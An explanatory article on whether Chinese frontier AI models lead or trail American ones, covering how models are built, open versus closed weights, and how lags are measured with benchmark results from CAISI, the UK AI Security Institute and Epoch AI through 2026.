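# Whether China is ahead or behind in frontier AI, and what its catch-up record means for claims of a race

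## The developers, the technology and the dispute over who leads

Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Companies in the United States and China build the strongest of these models, and since about 2017 politicians, executives and analysts have argued over which country leads. At the end of 2026, American companies hold the top places in public rankings, and Chinese companies are several months behind by most estimates. Chinese companies often publish their trained models, while American companies mostly keep theirs private. Close observers still disagree about how large the gap is, whether it is shrinking, and how it would change if the Americans slowed down.

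### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called parameters, or weights. An automatic procedure adjusts them a little at a time as the network processes examples.

Most of this happens in pre-training. Developers collect text from across the internet, filter it, and run it through the network. At each point the network assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the weights slightly to make the prediction more accurate. After trillions of steps the network has learned grammar, facts and programming languages, because they all help it predict the text. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing power these chips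 supply, known as compute, is the main reason a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch.

Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that does what a user asks. In post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, reward it for answers that human raters prefer, and give it mathematics or programming problems whose solutions a computer can check. Training on checkable problems has also taught models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which improves the results but uses more compute on every question. A developer can avoid much of this work through distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model.

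The last step is to run the model as an agent. Software gives the model tools such as a web browser or a code editor, carries out each action the model proposes and returns the result, repeating this until the task is done. Agents use far more compute than a chat, so price matters a good deal. In the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*, Dermot McGrath, who runs a Shanghai startup consultancy, describes having Anthropic's Claude Code draft a research plan and then handing the execution to agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The article puts the cost of one complex workload at $0.03 with DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

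A model's size is only a rough guide to its cost or quality. DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion per pass, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic do not disclose their models' parameter counts. Outsiders therefore compare models by benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed scoring method. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had changed its mix of tests only weeks earlier, which slightly disadvantaged the Chinese models,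 so these scores are not directly comparable with those from the summer.

### Open weights, closed weights and late releases

Once a model is finished, its developer decides whether to publish the weights. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access through a website or a programming interface can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. It loses that control if it publishes the weights, because anyone with the hardware can run an open-weight model, modify it and remove its safeguards.

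American companies mostly chose closed models because subscriptions and usage fees pay for the research, as DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) explains. Many leading Chinese developers chose open ones. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist whom DW interviewed, says that openness lets them enlist programmers worldwide to test and improve their models. Openness also lets a company short of chips reach users, because other people can run the model on theirs. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its compute, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. It published K3's weights on 27 July 2026, along with a technical report and three of its training tools, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*.

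Safety is one reason that some models come out late and others may never be released. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and for a government agency with the power to block releases. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he cited as evidence his own company's Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities had disrupted the field of cybersecurity. By the end of November Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). It had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) discusses alongside lawmakers' demands for an outright ban on superintelligent systems.

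Chinese developers have also had delays, though for different reasons. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but did not. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* attribute the delay partly to American companies getting better at blocking distillation, and they expect new limits on compute to push the launch into 2027.

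An unreleased model can still be very useful to the company that has it. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems. Anthropic now prohibits the use of any new model that advances the frontier for research on its successors during the first 14 days, except for safety work. A public ranking covers only models that outsiders can test, so it will understate the capabilities of whichever side is holding more back. The evidence of holding back is currently stronger for the American side.

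### The companies

Five American developers matter most here. OpenAI started the present commercial contest when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI researchers, makes the Claude models and had the top-ranked public model in late November 2026. Google released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks that autumn. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has funded an advocacy group whose advertisements warn of an AI race with China. Elon Musk's xAI is now part of SpaceX and appears in some rankings as SpaceXAI.

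DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the Chinese developer best known abroad, since its R1 model unsettled stock markets around the world in January 2025. It is now adapting its software to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Moonshot trains its Kimi models on rented compute and prefers overseas providers, which leaves it exposed to American rules. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models on comparatively little money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts Z.ai's funding rounds and stock-market listing together at around $2 billion, compared with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone has invested in OpenAI. Alibaba, the e-commerce group, previewed Qwen3.8-Max, a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, in July 2026. ByteDance, which created TikTok, is strongest in video, where its Seedance model leads the field. Tencent is involved partly as an investor,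 and recently joined Alibaba in backing Kling, a rival video tool, in a $2.8 billion financing round.

The presence of so many Chinese developers is fairly new. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, told the Los Angeles Times that R1 had looked exceptional, but that the releases of summer 2026 suggested "a repeatable system for producing models close to the global frontier".

### Why the answer matters

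Governments and companies cite China's position when they decide how fast to develop AI. In July 2026 Donald Trump said he was weighing safety controls on American models but did not want restrictions under which "we come in second to China". In September he rejected calls for a slowdown outright (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which set off that exchange, calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up, and for the United States to keep its lead as they do so. A policy paper from Anthropic argues that democracies must stay ahead and that their advantage in compute keeps them there.

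Transformer, a publication on AI policy, traces this line of argument to 2017, when Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system with the full range of human abilities) and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2024 a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz used the same warning against a California bill on safety testing. OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times.

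People cite competition with China to defend conflicting policies. Officials under Joe Biden used it to justify restricting chip sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling them. When R1 appeared, Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. An argument used for all these purposes deserves some suspicion, and Transformer describes plenty of motives for making it. But a company with something to sell may still be right about its competitors.

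Chinese institutions also use the comparison for their own purposes. *China narrowing AI gap with US*, published in the state newspaper China Daily in October 2026, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Another state paper, the Global Times, dismissed Amodei's essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI development, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

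The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* covers the accusations of September 2026.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's State Council publishes a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030 | Transformer |
| October 2022 | The United States imposes its first broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China | Transformer |
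| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Transformer |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 on the day Trump takes office | Transformer |
| July 2025 | Trump's AI Action Plan declares a race for "global dominance" | Transformer |
| July 2026 | Moonshot unveils Kimi K3 and publishes its weights | Lv |
| 8 September 2026 | The FBI and two other US agencies accuse Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation | The Korea Times |
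| September 2026 | Amodei calls for a slower pace; Trump refuses | Kumari |
| 19 November 2026 | A US rule restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips | The Business Times |
| December 2026 | Anthropic's next pre-training run is on hold until January | Freedom Bunker |

### Ahead now, gaining, and after a slowdown

People who argue about the race often treat three questions as one: who is ahead now, who is gaining, and who would win if one side slowed.

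Who is ahead now depends on the date and on what is being compared. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divided the contest into compute, models and applications, and put America ahead in the first two and China as most likely to dominate the third. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 also puts China ahead in publications, patents and industrial robots, though a country can lead in all of those without having the strongest model. The Index found that the gap in models had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7 percent in March, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. If so, China Daily's 3 percent in October was not the lowest on record, at least on Stanford's scale, though the two figures probably come from different measures.

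A single good result can mislead about who is gaining, which has to be judged over time. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' measure in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. A follower that launches a model between two American releases will appear to have almost caught up, and a few weeks later it may appear to have fallen back, even though its rate of progress has not changed.

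No ranking can show who would win if one side slowed, because that depends on why the follower moves as fast as it does. Amodei reasons that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. His conclusion holds if those projects would keep their speed without American models to follow. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* doubts that they would, and estimates that China's distance from the frontier, now six or seven months, would be about twice as long if its developers could not follow American work. If American developers made no progress for a year, Chinese developers might close the present gap at about their current pace, because they would still have American work to copy. After that they would have to make advances without a model to copy, and would probably move more slowly.

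Few of those who invoke the US lead have said how large it would have to be to make a slowdown safe. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a recent trip to Washington on which several people said that the United States should get further ahead of China first and would then be more comfortable slowing down. None of them had a clear answer when asked how far ahead it would need to be.

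## What it means to be ahead, and how a lead is measured

People who say how far ahead the United States is, or should be, commonly use one of two measures. A time lag is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. A score gap is the difference between two models' results on the same test at the same date. The two measures can move in opposite directions, though news reports often treat them as interchangeable.

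### Months and points

If the leader improves steadily, the score gap between leader and follower equals the follower's time lag multiplied by the points the leader gains per month. The research group Epoch AI tracks the leader's speed with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, has 150 points on that scale. The first reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, appeared in September 2024. Since then, Epoch AI has seen the top score rise by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

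A follower 12 months behind a leader that gains 6 points a year trails by 6 points. If the leader speeds up to 14 points a year while the follower cuts its lag to eight months, the follower trails by more than 9 points. The lag in months has fallen by a third while the gap in points has grown by more than half, and a headline could truthfully report either. Such a speed-up is realistic, since Epoch AI dates a 90 percent acceleration of the frontier to April 2024. A follower that has stayed the same number of months behind since before then is now almost twice as far behind in points.

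In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. The backward-looking lag is based on when the leader passed the follower's present level, and the forward-looking lag on when the follower will reach the leader's present level. If both improve at a steady rate, the backward-looking lag is the score gap divided by the leader's speed, and the forward-looking lag is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. With a gap of 10 points, a leader gaining 15 points a year and a follower gaining 10, the lag is 8 months looking backward and 12 looking forward. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated about 5 months backward and 8.6 to 11 forward, counting the forward figure from the April 2026 launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. A leader that is thinking of stopping needs the forward-looking figure,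 but that has to be forecast, while the backward-looking lag can be calculated from past results.

Even the record allows more than one measure of the lag, because scores jump when new models are released. A new Chinese model will usually score somewhere between two older American ones. Counting from the weaker model's release overstates the lag, while counting from the stronger model's release understates it. Fitting a smooth line through each country's best models avoids that choice but hides any sudden change of pace.

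Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. The time halved from one era to the next. This shows that new techniques are spreading faster, but open models could still be as far behind the current leader as before, because closed models keep improving after the first one in each era. Cloutier and colleagues also find that the gap moves in cycles, widening when one company makes an advance and narrowing as others work out how it was done. A comparison made late in a cycle will therefore make the followers look closer than they usually are.

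### One scale for many tests

Giving a country a single score requires combining the results of many tests. The simplest way is to average the percentages, but an average counts a point on an easy test the same as a point on a hard one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre for AI models, uses item response theory instead. Psychologists developed this method for school examinations, to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty at the same time. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

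Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Above that point the probability climbs towards 100 percent without reaching it. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

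p / (1 − p) = e^(θ − δ).

If two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds of solving it is e^(θ₁ − θ₂). The task's difficulty cancels out, so the difference in capability, θ₁ − θ₂, describes the gap between the models on every task. CAISI estimates the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduce the observed results, then rescales the capabilities to make them easier to read.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

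CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, and published the results on 1 May. It ran nine benchmarks in five fields. One of them, PortBench, is CAISI's own private benchmark. The ARC-AGI-2 tasks are semi-private, so a few outside parties may have seen them.

| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
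| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing faults in public software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Expert-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
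| Three mathematics contests | Advanced school mathematics | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| Combined score | | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

On this scale 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 led V4 by 460 points, so its odds were 3^(460/200), or about 12.5 times, as good. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves a certain task 90 percent of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Dividing 9 by 12.5 gives V4 odds of 0.72 to 1, or a success rate of about 42 percent. The same 460 points produce very different score gaps on easier and harder tasks:

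| GPT-5.5 solves | V4 Pro would solve | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89% | 10 points |
| 90% | 42% | 48 points |
| 50% | 7% | 43 points |
| 10% | 1% | 9 points |

These figures are approximate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, uses a scale on which 400 points represent a tenfold increase in the odds. The difference would then be 14-fold and V4's success rate 39 percent. The tripling given in May was presumably rounded.

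CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report had put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. The scores behind these conclusions could both be accurate. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, and in CAISI's own table V4 beats Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and in all three mathematics contests. A developer can arrive at a two-month gap by reporting mainly the tests its model does well on, whereas CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

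The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objects that CAISI probably has a political agenda of its own, which is a reasonable suspicion because the centre belongs to a government that wants to be ahead. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has come to much the same view of Chinese models' hacking abilities. In 70 narrow cybersecurity tests, described in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), AISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was closest to Opus 4.6, which came out 4.3 months earlier. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's cyber abilities to the same model in July. The two institutes work together and published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), so AISI's results are not fully independent confirmation, and they cover only cybersecurity.

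The Decoder also contrasts the widening gap in CAISI's chart with the Artificial Analysis index, where the gap between the two countries has stayed about the same. The two charts can both be right, because Artificial Analysis uses a scale that stops at 100, which squeezes the strongest models together, while CAISI's scale has no ceiling. In its text, CAISI says that the American frontier tends to be roughly eight months ahead, and does not mention a widening lead. If the lag in months stayed steady while the leader's progress accelerated, the gap in scores would still widen.

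The choice of weights is a more serious weakness. CAISI gave each of its five fields equal weight, so the single benchmarks for hacking and abstract reasoning, where V4 did worst, each counted as much as three mathematics contests combined. CAISI had also run V4 on only some of the hacking tasks and estimated the rest. Other weights would have produced a shorter lag, though no set of weights is neutral. A small change in the tests can also easily look like a change in the lag. In July CAISI put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, about six months behind, an apparent gain of two months for China since V4. But the July calculation left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's worst tests, which may account for some of the gain.

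The formula simplifies by assuming that one underlying ability explains performance on every task and that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Epoch's index relaxes the second assumption by giving each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. CAISI defends the simpler version, saying it predicts results well.

Test conditions also affect the measured lag. CAISI ran every model in the same agent software with the same limits on use. This is fair in one sense, but it may handicap a model trained to work with different tools. For the mathematics contests in July, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. Adjustments of that size could move the lag by some weeks, perhaps a month or two, but would not reduce it from eight months to two.

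Measuring a lag by capability also leaves out price. CAISI compared V4's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the American model nearest to it in ability and price per token. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A buyer who needs only that level of ability may reasonably regard V4 as the leader.

### Why 2.7 percent and 3 percent sound so small

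Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent, which seems hard to reconcile with a lag of eight months. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. A formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the votes into scores. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, scored 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 percent of the Chinese model's score.

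That division has no meaning, because the zero point of chess ratings is arbitrary and only the differences between them carry information. Arena could subtract 1,000 from every model's rating without changing any prediction about who would win. The scores would then be 503 and 464, and the same 39 points would be a lead of 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6 percent. The choice of divisor also affects the result. Stanford HAI gives the lead of closed models over open ones as 3.3 percent in one place and 3.4 percent in another, apparently because it divided the same 49 points by the higher score in one calculation and by the lower score in the other.

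On the usual chess rating scale, a model with a 39-point lead wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56 percent. If people compared the two models 100 times, they would prefer the American answer about 56 times and the Chinese one about 44 times. This gap is small, and it is good evidence that most people would notice little difference in everyday use. It is much weaker evidence about difficult work, because many Arena prompts are easy enough for both models to answer well, and votes on those prompts depend on style or are close to random.

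The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed" to 2.7 percent from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in 2023. The 2023 figures are differences in the share of questions that models answered correctly on other tests, so the comparison mixes two units. Arena's past scores support a more modest version of the claim. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open one by 174 points, a win rate of about 73 percent, and by March 2026 the lead was 49 points, or 57 percent. The US lead over China also shrank, to 5 points over DeepSeek's R1 in February 2025, but had grown to 39 points a year later.

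The 3 percent US lead that Bloomberg Intelligence found in October 2026 is almost certainly the "lowest on record" that China Daily reported that month. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, it compares the scores of Anthropic's best model (83.4) and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash (81.1) on LiveBench, a set of questions, puzzles and tasks. The lead had been about 9 percent in May and 15 percent earlier in the year. A percentage makes sense here because LiveBench has a true zero point, but both models are near the top of the scale, where differences shrink. If the scores are read as shares of correct answers, Anthropic's model failed on 16.6 percent of the questions and DeepSeek's on 18.9 percent, so DeepSeek's made about 14 percent more errors. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese, so DeepSeek's close score doesn't show that China's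 whole industry has caught up.

The gap looks much larger on harder tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes results from a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored only 9.2 percent, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1.2 percent and Kimi K3 zero. Calculated in Bloomberg's way, DeepSeek's shortfall would be 87 percent. But Surge sells data to AI companies and designed the test itself, and scores this low depend on a handful of successes, so the 87 percent figure is no more trustworthy than the 3 percent one. On the revised Artificial Analysis index of late November, the best Chinese model's shortfall would be 28 percent, so a percentage is almost no use for judging who is ahead unless the test is named.

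### Tests that models have seen before

Benchmark questions often end up on the internet and then in training data, so a model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out. This is called contamination, and it raises scores without raising ability. A developer can also raise scores in a milder way, without leaked answers, by training its model on tasks that closely resemble a popular benchmark, or by trying many versions and publishing the one that scores best. In 2025 critics accused Meta of doing such things with its Llama 4 model. Stanford HAI notes that Meta disputed the accusation.

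The usual remedy is a held-out test, whose questions or answers the tester keeps private. V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private programming test than on a public one. On the public SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On the private PortBench, they scored 44 and 78. PortBench is harder for both models, which would widen the gap by itself, but difficulty does not explain all of it, because GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 1.5 times V4's on the public test and 4.5 times on the private one. GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern. Z.ai placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in programming, but on PortBench CAISI measured 41.7 percent for GLM-5.2 and 60.7 for Opus 4.8.

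Whether a developer has worked towards a test seems to matter more than whether the test is public, since V4 did badly on CTF-Archive, which is public as well. Programming benchmarks that appear in every launch announcement attract the most work. This doesn't show that the Chinese developers cheated, and American companies have the same incentive. SPAR, a research programme in AI safety, compared 194 scores published by developers with independent results for the same models and benchmarks. It found that the developers' figures were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no statistically significant difference between American and Chinese companies. If both sides inflate their scores equally, the comparison between them is distorted less than the scores are, but it is still distorted because a model near the top of a test has less room for inflation than a weaker one.

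### Chinese models and open-weight models

Many published lags compare open-weight models with closed ones, but readers take them as comparisons of China with the United States. For example, the UK institute's cyber study found that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presented this as China gaining on America. That reading was mostly sound, since the open-weight models were GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, both Chinese. Tom's Hardware goes further and uses Mozilla's estimate of the lag for open-weight models, three to six months, as the starting point for a forecast that Chinese models will fall nine months behind.

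Chinese models and open-weight models are overlapping but distinct categories. Epoch AI's data include gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Qwen3-Max, which Alibaba offers only through a programming interface. Dola-Seed, the best Chinese model on Arena in March, ranked above the best open-weight model, GLM-5, so using open weights as a stand-in for China would have missed China's leader. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, while its average for Chinese models since 2023 was seven months. Meta probably accounts for some of the difference, because its Llama 3.1 brought open models within 7 Arena points of the closed leader in August 2024 without improving China's position. If Chinese developers stopped publishing weights, the lag of open models would grow even if China's did not.

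### Models that outsiders cannot test

According to scaling01, Anthropic's employees had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though that version may have differed from the later one. Selected outside organisations received it on 7 April. Claude Fable 5, which has about the same ECI score, reached the general public in June. A ranking of public models would therefore have left out the best model for about three and a half months.

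How much this distorts the result depends on the measure. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI recorded 21.4 percent for GLM-5.2, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 57.2 for Mythos Preview. The American lead is 19 percentage points without Mythos Preview and 36 with it. The forward-looking lag also grows, because China has further to go to catch up. The backward-looking lag barely changes, because it depends on when American models first passed GLM-5.2's level, which they did before Mythos Preview.

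Release dates also distort the backward-looking lag when American and Chinese companies hold finished models for different lengths of time. If American companies wait three months before releasing a finished model and Chinese companies wait one, a lag counted from release to release is two months too short. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States adds about a month. The delay can be much longer for a single model. Epoch AI's data lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024, when the company announced it, and released on 16 April 2025. A lag counted from the announcement is almost four months longer than one counted from the release.

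## Measured results from 2023 to 2026

Epoch AI's index is the longest record of both countries' models on one scale. In its data, which end in December 2025, American developers built every model that has held the top score since 2023, and the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. The lag was always at least four months and peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

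For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model then available and counted back to the last day when the leading American model was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models took a long time to match GPT-4, which raises the average, so the seven-month average probably overstates the usual lag after mid-2024. But the lag did not shrink steadily. When the data ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, which was then eight months old.

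A later set of Epoch AI's scores, which runs to May 2026, shows how irregular the movement was.

| Date | Best Chinese model | Score | Best public American model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 145.8 | Grok 4 (xAI) | 147.4 | 1.6 |
| Mid-December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 7.7 |
| Late January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 148.2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 6.0 |
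| Late April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 7.8 |

In July 2025 Alibaba's model came within two points of the best American one, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score, so the race looked nearly level. GPT-5 came out two weeks later and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November, while the best Chinese score hardly changed for the rest of the year. By December the gap was almost five times as wide as in late July.

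CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot had released on 6 November 2025, and found it the most capable Chinese model to date. It roughly matched GPT-5 on general knowledge and mathematics but trailed it on agent work. It scored 89.3 percent on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, against GPT-5's 89.8, and 93.1 percent on problems from a Stanford mathematics contest, against 91.8. On the agent tests, K2 Thinking solved 40 percent of the hacking challenges in Cybench, no more than DeepSeek V3.1 had, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. In repairing public software it scored 56.2 percent, behind GPT-5 (63.0) and the older Claude Opus 4 (66.7).

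CAISI called K2 Thinking only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. That seems a little harsh, since the best Chinese score on CVE-Bench, which tests whether models can exploit known software flaws, had risen from 36.7 percent to 50.5 percent. But that was still about 15 points below the scores of two American models that had been out for months.

### GLM-5.2 and the British hacking tests

Chinese developers did better in the first half of 2026. Kimi K2.6, released in April, was about five months behind on Epoch AI's scale. That lag is counted from the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model to score higher. From January to May, open-weight models lagged by an average of four months and 8 points, according to Epoch AI, and the best open-weight models in that period were all Chinese.

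Epoch AI's average lag of four months depends on a generous rule for when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the resamples. If the rule had required the open model's score to be higher outright, the average would have been six months. Epoch AI also warns that its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and American companies do not always release their best models.

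Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI put it about six months behind overall. It came within two points of GPT-5.5 on each of three school mathematics contests, with scores between 95 and 99 percent, so those contests no longer showed a clear difference between the two models. On the hacking challenges in CTF-Archive, it scored 39 percent, compared with 71 percent for GPT-5.5.

The UK's AI Security Institute has published the most detailed evidence that the gap narrowed, though only for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty, the hardest requiring more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which is four months older, at every level. DeepSeek V4 Pro was comparable to a model five months older.

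In the other kind of test, the model has to break into a simulated network without help. The Last Ones requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled at about the same point as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI's earlier estimate of six to ten months came from internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Its newer estimate of four to seven months comes from these two results for GLM-5.2.

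DeepSeek V4 Pro falls outside that range. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models of its time. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them. It also did little to draw out the open-weight models' best performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

The older models in these comparisons date from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

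General-purpose indexes gave shorter lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, the same as a GPT model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60, because the American companies had improved so much in the spring.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, a month after GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 points, 13 more than Moonshot's previous model. Only Claude Fable 5 (60) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (59) scored higher, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reported that between early June and mid-July, the number of developers with a model above 50 rose from two to six, and Anthropic's lead over its nearest rival shrank from four points to one.

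Results on individual tests varied much more. K3 became the first Chinese model to top Code Arena's front-end ranking, in which people compare web pages and interfaces built by different models. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports both that result and K3's poor result on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of expert-level mathematics problems. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) covers a test of office work on private files, and UK AISI and CAISI tested hacking ability.

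| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena, front-end design (rating) | 1,679 | 1,631 | The Decoder |
| AA-Briefcase, private office tasks (rating) | 1,543 | 1,574 | Artificial Analysis |
| GDPval-AA v2, professional tasks (rating) | 1,668 | 1,760 | Artificial Analysis |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 39% | close to 90% | The Decoder |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 28.5 | UK AISI / CAISI |
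| ExploitBench, flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | UK AISI / CAISI |

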